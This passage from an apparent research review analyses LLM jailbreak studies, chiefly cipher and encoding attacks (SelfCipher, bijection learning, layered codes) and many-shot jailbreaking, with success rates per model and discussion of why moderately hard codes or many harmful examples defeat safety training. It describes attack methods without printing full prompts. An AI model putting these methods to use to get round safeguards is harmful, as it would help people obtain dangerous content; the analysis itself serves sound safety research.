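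GPT-4 could also use codes that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. Human readers checked 50 replies in each code and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant. GPT-4's replies were valid 86% of the time in Morse code and 94% in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored zero in both. A polite refusal evidently counts as valid, because both models scored 100% on unencoded requests without giving any unsafe replies. Validity can therefore serve as a rough measure of understanding.

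Dividing the unsafe rate by the valid rate then gives an estimate of how often a model complies with requests it understands. The table below covers only crime requests. The first number in each pair is for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the second is for GPT-4. UTF and Unicode are two ways of representing Chinese characters as computer codes.

| Code | Valid replies | Unsafe replies | Unsafe ÷ valid |
|---|---|---|---|
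| ASCII (English) | 48% / 100% | 37.2% / 68.3% | 78% / 68% |
| UTF (Chinese) | 52% / 98% | 39.2% / 46.2% | 75% / 47% |
| Unicode (Chinese) | 72% / 98% | 26.6% / 10.7% | 37% / 11% |
| SelfCipher (English) | 100% / 96% | 38.2% / 70.9% | 38% / 74% |
| SelfCipher (Chinese) | 100% / 100% | 35.7% / 53.3% | 36% / 53% |

For the three real codes, GPT-4 complied with a smaller share of what it understood than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. On these figures, GPT-4's better reading of the codes is enough to explain why it gave more unsafe replies in ASCII and UTF. In Chinese Unicode, GPT-4 was the safer model even before the division, although its average over all eleven areas was worse (45.2%, compared with 17.4%). The division is rough because the two rates come from samples of different sizes and the judge may have marked some garbled replies as unsafe.

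SelfCipher gives the opposite result. It tells the model to communicate in "Cipher Code", but the request, the examples and the reply are all in ordinary language. Both models understood nearly everything, yet GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies almost twice as often in English. Decoding skill can't be the only reason GPT-4 did worse in these experiments.

Yuan and colleagues found that the SelfCipher attack depended on both the instruction about Cipher Code and the harmful examples in its prompt. Without the instruction, GPT-4's unsafe rate in English fell from 70.9% to 1.0%, and without the examples it fell to 3.0%. Replacing the words "Cipher Code" with "English" also lowered it to 1.0%.

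Yuan's team suggest that language models have a "secret cipher", which the word "cipher" activates. They also say GPT-4 behaves unsafely because it is better at following instructions, and that may be enough to explain SelfCipher. A model that follows strange instructions and imitates examples more faithfully will also do so when the examples are harmful. In the simple model's terms, compliance rose with capability. SelfCipher is also a kind of role-play, since it tells the model to act as an expert in a code, so not every role-play prompt became less effective between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

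The examples mattered just as much when the requests were in a real code. When harmless examples replaced the harmful ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate for ASCII dropped from 68.3% to 2.0%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's dropped only from 37.2% to 22.6%, which made the older model the less safe of the two. The examples may also help explain why CipherChat's results differ from those of Yong and colleagues, who tested the same June version of GPT-4 with Base64 and found that it refused almost everything. Their prompts had no harmful examples, and in CipherChat's tests without any examples, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to only 6.5% of ASCII requests.

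Other models in the study show that a model can read a code without giving unsafe answers. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of ASCII requests, and none of them was unsafe. SelfCipher got unsafe replies 6% of the time from Claude 2 and 70% of the time from Falcon-Chat, an open model with 180 billion parameters. Falcon-Chat could not use ASCII at all, so skill with codes does not explain why it was vulnerable to SelfCipher.

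Yuan and colleagues also tried ciphers they made by shuffling the alphabet, but these failed even with more than ten examples. Three years later, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that newer models could learn an unfamiliar cipher from the prompt, while older or smaller ones produced gibberish. Rivasseau used very small samples and switched off the models' reasoning.

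### Counting only the requests a model understood

Dividing one published rate by another is a poor substitute for labeling each reply for whether the model understood the request. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this labeling by hand for 382 cases on eight models. Their attack replaces the revealing words in a request with harmless ones and gives the model a list for translating them back. They sent requests either in a single message or in pieces over several turns, and sometimes asked for the reply in a Caesar cipher.

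Within each family, the larger models usually understood more of the single-message attacks. Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in order of size, understood 52%, 72% and 94%, and Llama 3 understood 67% at 8 billion parameters and 94% at 70 billion. OpenAI's models were an exception, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 25%, GPT-4 at 77% and the newer GPT-4o at only 52%.

Averaged over all eight models, single-message attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time overall and 28.7% of the time when the model understood the request. For attacks spread over several turns, the rates were 24.1% and 36.1%. Failure to understand therefore protected the models to some extent, but most attacks failed even when the model understood the request. Gibbs and colleagues counted every refusal as understood. Some models may have refused without understanding the request, so the true success rates for understood requests could be higher.

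An average over eight models cannot show whether the stronger ones complied more or less often than the weaker ones once they understood a request, but the results for splitting the message over several turns are more informative. Every attack that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo over several turns also worked as a single message, and a third of the successful attacks on it worked only as a single message. For Claude 3 Opus, 42% of successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8% only as a single message. It seems that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the longer format, while Opus could follow it and was more vulnerable to it than to a single message.

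Asking for the reply in a cipher did not change the overall success rate, but among understood requests it raised the success rate from 22.9% to 38.6% for single-message attacks and from 26.7% to 54.1% for several-turn attacks. Gibbs and colleagues suspect mismatched generalization. If so, the cipher made the models both more confused and more compliant, and the two effects cancelled out in the overall rate. A stronger model would no longer be confused but might still be more compliant. Selection could also explain some of the increase among understood requests, because the requests counted as understood differ with and without the cipher.

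### What changes between releases

Comparing releases can show that an attack works on a new model but failed on its predecessor, or that a known attack no longer works. Either result is useful to know before deploying a model, but the comparison can't show the cause, since capabilities and safety training usually change together.

Measuring the decoding rate can show whether a model understood a request, but not why it refused. GPT-4o read every Base64 request in Handa and colleagues' test, so the attack's low success rate must come from low compliance. GPT-4o may have refused because it is better at recognizing harm in any format, or because OpenAI had trained it on harmful requests in Base64. Handa and colleagues favor the second explanation, because developers can easily add common codes to safety training and GPT-4o answered more requests in codes the team had invented than in Base64.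 Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect GPT-4o to resist an unfamiliar code.

A falling success rate can also mean that the newer model lacks a skill. *Invitations to Search* (2026) describes this problem in a study of whether coding agents go looking for backdoors. The average rate was 7% to 8% for two OpenAI models from 2025 and below 1% for two from March 2026. Better safety training could explain the drop, but the newest and smallest model may have been unable to complete the necessary steps. A newer model is not always more capable, especially when developers release small, cheap versions alongside their best models.

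The choice of attacks can also create a trend. Wei and colleagues picked their role-play prompts from the most popular ones on a jailbreak-sharing site, where users had presumably voted for prompts that worked on the models they had. Such prompts will tend to do worse on the next model, since nobody chose them for working there. When researchers develop an attack on a new model and then try it on an old one, the bias is reversed. This selection effect can't fully explain the Base64 results, because GPT-3.5 Turbo plainly failed to read Base64, but it may exaggerate the contrast between the two groups.

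OpenAI (2025) gives a similar warning about a test in which users try to talk a model out of its standing instructions. Human testers had found the prompts by working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them word for word on Anthropic's models. The Claude models did better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had expected this because the prompts targeted weaknesses in its own models. Claude might have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

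Safety does not always improve from one release to the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports how often four generations of Google's Gemma models gave harmful answers to 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak: 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. Testing only two consecutive generations could therefore suggest that the models were getting worse (second to third) or improving rapidly (third to fourth).

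Franco found a similar reversal among Anthropic's models. In one attack, another model rewrites the request once, using persuasion techniques that include role-play. The attack succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.4% to Fable 5, and 7.6% to the later Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that plain-language framing will keep getting less effective, even if the famous role-play prompts of 2023 no longer work.

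A model can also look more robust because it replies less often. In an attack that repeatedly rewrote the prompt based on the model's replies, success rates were 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, so nearly all of Fable 5's advantage came from replying less often. For the persuasion attack, excluding attempts without a reply barely changed the differences between the models.

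Comparing the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 comes closest to separating the effects of skill from those of safety training, because the model's skills probably changed little between them. Such pairs are rare, but researchers can instead vary the difficulty of the encoding on a single model, which keeps the safety training constant.

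## Experiments that vary how hard the encoding is

When researchers send one model the same requests in easier and harder codes, its size, skills and safety training all stay the same, so none of them can explain a change in the success rate.

Even when researchers test a single model, two codes may differ in familiarity as well as difficulty, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests in Base64 but not in some rarer code. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by generating a new code at random for each attempt. The developer can't have put that exact code in the safety data, and the researchers can make the code harder in small steps.

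### An invented code of adjustable difficulty

Huang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the encoding in an attack they call bijection learning. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from the letters of the alphabet to other letters, numbers or word pieces. The attacker teaches the model a random mapping through worked examples in the prompt, then makes the harmful request in that code. The main control on difficulty is how many letters the mapping changes, from none, which leaves plain English, to all 26. Mapping letters to numbers is harder for a model than mapping them to other letters, and longer numbers are harder still.

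To save money, Huang and colleagues ran their main sweep of difficulties on two models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 35 harmful requests and six attempts at each. For both models, the attack worked best at intermediate difficulties and became less effective as the encoding got easier or harder.

The failed replies help explain this shape. When the code changed only a few letters, the models understood it and often gave a standard refusal. As the code changed more letters, the models refused less and instead produced incoherent text, such as a single phrase repeated over and over, or short replies that repeated the input and offered to help. Making a code easier can therefore strengthen or weaken the attack, depending on how hard the code was at first.

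Huang and colleagues also measured how well models could work in each code by asking them MMLU exam questions in it. All four models they tested this way lost accuracy steadily as the codes became harder. The attack never worked when accuracy had fallen to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. As accuracy rose from there, attack success also rose, then peaked and fell as the code approached plain English.

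A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests in plain English, and a model can't usefully answer a request it can't read at all. If any encoding between these extremes works, success must rise to a peak and then fall as the encoding gets harder. The quadratic curve that Huang and colleagues fitted to each model's results adds little evidence of a peak, because a quadratic always has exactly one turning point. The peak's position and height are more informative.

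Other researchers have found that newer models also become less vulnerable when the encoding gets too hard. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) tested reasoning models on requests encoded with several layered ciphers. When the ciphers were chosen at random, the attack's success declined from four layers onwards, and at six layers Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recover only about half of the requests.

The best difficulty also seems to depend on the request. *MetaCipher* (2025) covers 12 models and 21 ciphers, and some requests failed in every cipher. Many of these succeeded once the researchers hid either more or fewer of the harmful words. An average over many requests can therefore obscure which difficulty works best for each one.

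### Is the peak higher for more capable models?

Huang and colleagues make the bolder claim that more capable models have higher peaks. In an earlier version of their paper, they report that models with higher MMLU accuracy at their peak also had higher attack success there, and conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of them, was the most susceptible. In the final version, which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, they limit the comparison to models from the same family, though they still write in the abstract that more capable models are "more severely jailbroken".

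Their main results fit even the narrower claim poorly. The table below gives success rates on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. In the "known codes" column, a request counts as answered if it worked in any of eleven existing encodings, including Base64, ROT13 and Morse code.

| Model | Known codes | Invented code | Attempts per request with the invented code |
|---|---|---|---|
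| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.7% | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 27.8% | 78.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.9% | 86.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 64.1% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 59.1% | 40 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest rate, but Claude 3 Opus has a lower rate than the much smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o has a lower rate than GPT-4o mini. With 320 requests, differences of four or five percentage points could be due to chance. On a smaller set of 50 requests from AdvBench, another standard collection, the rates are 88% for GPT-4o mini and 66% for GPT-4o, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

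The claim is still unsupported after accounting for the unequal numbers of attempts. GPT-4o had slightly more attempts than GPT-4o mini on HarmBench and still answered fewer requests. It had fewer attempts on AdvBench (39, compared with 47), but Huang and colleagues set each limit at the point where further attempts added few successes. The Claude models were more vulnerable than the OpenAI models even with about half as many attempts, so equal limits would probably have widened that difference.

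A better defense of the claim is that the test may have missed GPT-4o's peak. Huang and colleagues tuned the code's difficulty mainly on the cheaper models and used the same difficulty for GPT-4o as for GPT-4o mini, which would be too easy if more capable models peak at harder codes. GPT-4o's safety training may also have been better. Huang and colleagues describe the version they tested as a later release with stronger safety tuning, and an automated attack with a reported 94% success rate on an early release succeeded only about 34% of the time on the later one. Either explanation could be right, but comparing peaks across models brings back the confounding that holding the model fixed was supposed to remove.

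Among the Claude models, the combined success rate of the known codes halved from the least to the most capable model, while the invented code worked about as well on all three. That is what one would expect if Anthropic had improved its safety training on familiar encodings and the improvement didn't carry over to a random one. Among the OpenAI models, however, the known codes worked better on the more capable model and the invented code slightly worse.

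An independent test suggests that the height of the peak depends heavily on safety training. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for bijection learning at 36 settings on three small open models, chosen to range from weak to strong alignment. The best single setting succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral 7B but only 17% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size. The two models also respond very differently to harmful requests in plain English. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Mistral 7B refused 38% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 92%.

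### A second layer of code

Handa and colleagues varied difficulty more coarsely, by layering one code on another. Their basic code replaces some words in a request with other words, and the model gets a list for translating them back. The layered version encodes the result again. The table shows their results on 50 AdvBench requests, using the second layer that GPT-4o decoded best. Each pair of figures gives the share of requests the model decoded and the share of replies that a judge model marked unsafe.

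| Model | Unsafe replies with no code | One layer: decoded / unsafe | Two layers: decoded / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% / 88% | 0% / 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 82% / 54% | 8% / 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% / 66% | 2% / 24% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% / 40% | 92% / 78% |

With one layer of encoding, all four models could read the code, and the attack seemed to weaken as models improved. It succeeded 88% of the time on the smallest Llama, 54% on the larger one and 40% on GPT-4o. With two layers, only GPT-4o could still read most requests, and it became the most vulnerable of the four. The study therefore found both trends with the same requests, though researchers usually attribute them to different kinds of jailbreak.

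Much of the apparent weakening from Llama 8B to GPT-4o was already present when requests were unencoded. With only the nudging sentence that Handa and colleagues added to every prompt, Llama 8B gave unsafe replies to 66% of requests and GPT-4o gave none. Compared with this unencoded baseline, the one-layer code raised the rate of unsafe replies by 22 percentage points for Llama 8B, 6 for Llama 70B, 58 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

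Decoding skill does not fully explain the jump for GPT-4o either. It decoded slightly fewer requests with two layers than with one (92%, compared with 98%), yet gave almost twice as many unsafe replies. In terms of the earlier U × C × Q model, understanding fell a little, while compliance given understanding rose from roughly 41% to 85%. GPT-4o had to be able to read the second layer for the attack to work, but something else raised its compliance.

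Handa and colleagues tried four different second layers on the same encoded requests, and GPT-4o's results closely resemble the peak in bijection learning. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 78% and 72% of requests with the two layers it decoded well (92% and 80% decoded), but to only 30% and 42% with the two it decoded badly (26% and 14%). The rate was 8% for one version that it couldn't decode at all.

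Some of these unsafe rates are higher than the decoding rates, which is possible because a model can get the gist of a request without decoding all of it. Handa and colleagues found that models often decode a few words and infer the rest. They also tested decoding on 240 harmless sentences. The models did about 79% worse when the sentences consisted of random characters, so the models were relying on what a sentence was likely to say.

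Scoring errors may account for some of the excess too. The judge saw only the reply, not the request, so an unsafe reply to some other question would have counted as a success. It agreed only moderately well with three human readers on a sample of 50 replies. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.68.)

The pattern also didn't repeat on a second set of requests, JailbreakBench. There, the one-layer code succeeded 77% of the time on GPT-4o and 79% on the smaller Llama, so the most and least capable models were about equally vulnerable. Adding the same second layer left GPT-4o's rate almost unchanged at 74% and lowered the smaller Llama's to 62%, even though that Llama decoded only 4% of the requests. On AdvBench, the second layer raised GPT-4o's unsafe replies from 20 of 50 to 39 of 50, but this effect may depend on the requests. GPT-4o's rate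 also had less room to rise on JailbreakBench because it was already 77% with one layer.

The latest version of the paper adds two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b. On gpt-oss-20b, the best single-layer code succeeded 60% of the time and the best layered code 72%, although Handa and colleagues say that the judge often marked the model's responses unsafe because of harmful content in its reasoning. GPT-5 decoded 72% to 82% of the layered requests, depending on the code, but no combination succeeded on more than four of 50 requests (8%).

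Handa and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable to complex attacks as they get better at reasoning. That fits GPT-4o on AdvBench but not GPT-5, which they call the most robust model in the study. GPT-5 wasn't refusing every encoded request, since it correctly answered harmless ones that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to neutralize a poison. It seems to be past the peak in vulnerability, able to decode harmful requests and still refuse them.

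### What a jailbreak costs in accuracy

Success rates are a poor measure of answer quality, which Zhu and colleagues measured separately in the jailbreak tax study described earlier. Their five benchmarks consist of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, and range from recalling facts to planning laboratory work. The average losses below are calculated from the accuracy they report for each model with and without jailbreaks.

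| Claude model | Average share of normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 8% |

The jailbreak tax shrank at every step, but moving from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 hardly changed it. Most of the last reduction came from letting Opus 4.6 think at length before answering. But on a benchmark about planning how to copy genes, the extra thinking increased the relative loss in accuracy from 17% to 25%. Accuracy under jailbreaks rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, while normal accuracy rose more, from 75.8% to 97.0%.

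The 28 jailbreaks in these experiments also vary in difficulty, from simple letter swaps to elaborate combinations of codes. When Zhu and colleagues ranked each model's jailbreaks by how much loss each caused, from least to most, the loss stayed low up to a point and then climbed steeply. They interpret that point as the boundary between the jailbreaks a model can decode and those it can't. The steep climb began later for more capable models, which fits the correlation between decoding success and correct answers described earlier.

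Jailbreaks that added more tokens to a question tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69), and this also held among the ciphers alone (0.59). The loss in accuracy did not correlate significantly with how unusual the text was, measured by how badly Sonnet 4.5 predicted it.

The loss in performance also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, jailbreaks removed 21.8% of normal accuracy on difficult science questions that require reasoning, but 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with longer biology tasks, where the model had to use tools and delegate work, nine jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A small loss on exam questions may therefore understate how much a code would interfere with longer tasks.

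These experiments don't measure whether a model is willing to answer. A jailbreak that doesn't reduce Opus 4.6's accuracy might still fail on every harmful request. The results do suggest that poor answers will protect people less as models improve, because a jailbreak that gets past a strong model's refusals is more likely to get an answer as good as the model could normally give. This conclusion is based on one developer's models and assumes that jailbreaks affect accuracy on harmful questions the same way they do on harmless ones.

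### Strain or gaps in safety training?

There are two main explanations for why a moderately difficult code gets more harmful answers than an easy one. Huang and colleagues suggest that learning and using the code strains the model, which degrades or overloads its safeguards. The other explanation is mismatched generalization, a gap in the safety training.

Models' MMLU scores fall as codes get harder, so decoding clearly strains them in some sense. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated jailbreak competes for the capacity a model needs for multi-step reasoning. If judging whether a request is harmful takes the same capacity, a strained model should judge worse. But the evidence so far comes from exam questions. Recognizing that someone is asking for a weapon may be more like recalling a fact than solving a science problem, and scores fell least on recall tasks.

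Gaps in safety training could produce the same peak even if the encoding doesn't strain the model. A request with a few letters changed still looks much like the English text that safety training covered, so the model refuses. As more letters change, the resemblance fades, and the model may stop refusing well before it loses the ability to read the request. Changing more letters makes a request both harder to read and less like the text in safety training, so experiments with bijection learning can't easily separate the two explanations.

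GPT-4o could read both Base64 and the one-layer word code, but it was better at refusing prompts in Base64, the more familiar of the two. This gives some support to the idea of gaps, but it isn't conclusive, because even when a model reads two codes equally accurately, one can still be harder for it to decode. The jump to 78% with a second layer fits either explanation, since the extra layer made the prompt both harder to decode and less familiar.

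Zhang and colleagues ran a test that removed the need for decoding. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, matched by theme, to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions used homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes, inside a template labeling the text as encoded. Others used the same template with ordinary English text. The table shows the results for two of the models.

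| Model and type of request | Plain English | Template, ordinary text | Template, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | 93% refused | 99% refused | 98% refused |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | 10% refused | 83% refused | 99% refused |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful | 93% refused | 92% refused | 88% refused |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmless | 11% refused | 12% refused | 33% refused |

Llama nearly stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones when the prompt template introduced a code, even though there was nothing to decode. The difficulty of decoding therefore can't be the reason, but an unfamiliar or suspicious format could be. The template had little effect on Qwen, which became worse at telling the requests apart only when the characters changed, so the cause seems to differ between models.

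Llama refused too much, however, which is the opposite of a successful jailbreak. The result is more useful as a warning about the easy side of the peak, where a high refusal rate might mean that a model recognizes harm through the code, or only that it refuses anything in that format. In bijection learning, the MMLU test partly rules out blanket refusal, because the models answered harmless exam questions correctly in the easier codes. Many other cipher studies lack this check because they send no harmless requests.

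Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that gaps in safety training can be partial. They tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from three successive stages of training after pretraining. From the first stage to the last, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 points in plain English and from 20 to 46 points in homoglyphs. The training widened this difference by about the same amount in both formats, mainly by reducing refusals of harmless requests, but the difference remained about 35 points smaller for homoglyphs.

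The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If strain causes the peak, a stronger model should have less trouble with the same code and refuse more often, and attackers would have to keep inventing harder codes. If the cause is a gap in safety training, a stronger model may read the code better and keep answering until its developer trains it on similar formats. Huang and colleagues' curves can't settle this because they only show the effect of making the code easier. That also makes the code look more like English, which using a stronger model would not do.

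Researchers could separate the explanations by training a model to read an invented code fluently, using only harmless text. That would remove most of the strain without teaching the model to refuse requests in the code. If the model then began refusing harmful requests in the code, strain was probably the main problem. If it kept answering them, the gap in safety training would be the better explanation. The opposite test would pair a harmful request in plain English with a demanding but harmless task, which adds strain without disguising the request.

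## Many-shot prompting measured by prompt length and model size

Many-shot prompting relies on in-context learning rather than the ability to read a code. The prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's real question. Researchers can vary the number of exchanges to measure how the attack strengthens as they add more, and whether it strengthens faster in larger models.

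### From 8 examples to 205

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used three kinds of task: harmful requests, yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the examples taught the model to answer with insults. Most experiments were on Claude 2.0, and the table shows how often it gave harmful answers to four kinds of harmful request.

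| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

A handful of examples had almost no effect, and the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were much easier to get. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256.

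All five models gave the undesirable answer to nearly every psychopathy question once the prompt held more than about 128 examples. This shows that the attack works on more than one developer's models, but answering a questionnaire like a psychopath is far less dangerous than explaining how to commit a crime. For the harmful requests, a classifier labeled Claude 2.0's responses as refusals or potentially harmful answers. Its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time, but they did not measure how useful the answers were.

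Some members of the team repeated the test with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

### The power law

Success rate is a poor measure of an attack that almost never works, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful reply, which they could track even when the model would hardly ever write it. They report this as a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. It is 0 for a reply with a 100% chance, 1 for a 37% chance, and 10 for a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Lower values mean a more effective attack.

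They found that the average negative log-likelihood falls along a power law:

*average negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt. *C* sets how high the curve starts, and is unrelated to the compliance term in the earlier U × C × Q model. The exponent *α* sets how fast the curve falls as the attacker adds examples, and *K* is the floor it approaches. When *K* is 0, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where *C* sets its height and *α* sets its slope.

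The table below uses invented values to show the effect of the two main constants. *K* is 0 in every row, and the last column gives the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to 1.

| Case | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| A model that learns faster from examples | 10 | 0.6 | 46 |
| Safety training that multiplies C by 4 | 40 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
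| Safety training that halves α | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| Safety training that reduces α to 0 | 10 | 0 | No number is enough |

Multiplying *C* by 4 multiplies the number of examples needed by 4^(1/*α*), which is 16 when *α* is 0.5. If *α* were only 0.1, the attacker would need about a million times as many examples after the same training. Raising *C* can therefore be a weak or a very strong defense, depending on *α*.

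The negative log-likelihood doesn't translate directly into a success rate. For a one-word answer, it gives the probability of that answer. But a harmful request has many possible harmful replies, and each exact wording is extremely unlikely. Claude 2.0's values on these requests were in the hundreds even though the attack often worked. The curve is better for comparing attacks and defenses than for predicting how often a model will misbehave.

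Anil and colleagues then measured in-context learning on six ordinary datasets, including trivia and commonsense questions, using the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0. Performance also followed power laws. They take this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning rely on related mechanisms. If so, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging in-context learning.

Many processes produce power laws, so the resemblance is only suggestive. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that jailbreak success over repeated attempts also follows a power law, except on Llama 3 8B. Anil and colleagues also derived a power law from a toy model where one part of the network averages information from all the examples. The average gets less noisy as examples accumulate, and attack success approaches its limit with an exponent of 1. They left it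 to others to test whether real models work this way.

### Room for the examples and skill at learning from them

As with invented codes, a prompt can't be used unless all its examples fit in the context window. The 205-example prompts used roughly 340 tokens per example, so a 4,000-token window would have held about a dozen. With 16 examples, Claude 2.0 answered at most 6% of harmful requests in any category, so a model with a window that small would have been fairly safe from this version of the attack, however well it learned from examples.

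Context windows of about 4,000 tokens were normal at the start of 2023. By April 2024, some models could accept a million tokens or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post about the same research. A million tokens would hold about 2,900 examples of that length, about 14 times as many as in the 205-example prompts. If *α* were 0.5, the additional examples would offset safety training that had made *C* almost four times as large.

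The other requirement is skill at in-context learning. A weak learner may need more examples than a strong one, but there is no obvious threshold of skill at which the attack starts to work. The required skill also seems modest, since Mistral 7B was as easy to sway on the psychopathy questions as GPT-4 was. Many-shot prompting is therefore only loosely capability-gated, and a small model with a long context window may be vulnerable when a more capable model with a short one is not.

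### Do larger models learn the pattern faster?

To study the effect of model size, Anil and colleagues compared five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labeled from "tiny" to "huge". The larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. They also had larger exponents, so doubling the prompt's length helped the attacker more.

This is the most direct evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to many-shot prompting, but it is limited. Anil and colleagues give no parameter counts, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much vulnerability grows when a model doubles in size. The curves have no error bars, and the comparison covers only one developer's models. All five models had gone through reinforcement learning, but the paper doesn't establish that their safety training was equally effective.

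Anil and colleagues claim only that the attack is "often more effective on larger models", and Anthropic adds that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning "at least on some tasks".

An appendix to the paper gives a reason for that caution. Anil and colleagues fitted curves to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, using two harmless datasets: TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best description was a sum of two terms, one depending only on the number of examples and the other only on the size of the model:

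*negative log-likelihood = f(examples) + g(parameters)*

In this formula, a larger model has an advantage at every prompt length but doesn't learn faster from additional examples, because the exponent is the same for all sizes, unlike in the Claude 2.0 result, where it grew with size. The formula also didn't fit the same older models on the psychopathy questions, so the relationship between size and learning speed seems to depend on the task.

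If the exponent grows with model size, longer context windows will widen the gap in vulnerability between large and small models. If instead only the intercept changes, large models will remain easier targets by a fixed margin, which a modest amount of extra safety training might offset.

### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while a model went through ordinary safety training. Supervised training, in which the model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for them, both raised *C*, but neither reduced the exponent. The model became less likely to give a harmful reply to a short prompt, but additional examples weakened its resistance as quickly as before.

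Anthropic's researchers then trained a model specifically against the attack, teaching it to reply harmlessly to prompts with up to ten examples, whether the examples were harmful or harmless. In tests with up to 30 examples, *C* had risen again and the exponent had barely changed. They got the same result when they used reinforcement learning against the attack on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

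Training that only delays the jailbreak can still be enough to stop it if the number of examples needed no longer fits in the context window. Anil and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that combining many-shot prompting with another jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tested. An attacker could use this combination to undo some of the effect of training.

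Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for why training leaves the vulnerability in place. They treat the model as if it were estimating which of several tasks the prompt belongs to. It starts with a prior, meaning an initial probability for each task, and every example shifts the odds. With only two tasks, answering harmful questions and behaving normally, the idea reduces to:

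*odds of the harmful task = starting odds × r^n*

Here *r* is how many times more likely each example is under the harmful task than under the normal one. Safety training lowers the starting odds. If it cuts them by a factor of 1,000 and each example doubles the odds, ten more examples are enough to offset that reduction.

Under the power law, training that raises *C* multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, whereas under this Bayesian law, training that lowers the starting odds only adds a fixed amount to that number. Existing data don't show which law is more accurate. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were almost the same (0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law), and the difference was not statistically significant.

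Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior for harmful behavior, but with enough examples the model still assigned almost all of its probability to the harmful task. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' conclusion that training changes the model's initial tendencies more than what it can learn from the prompt.

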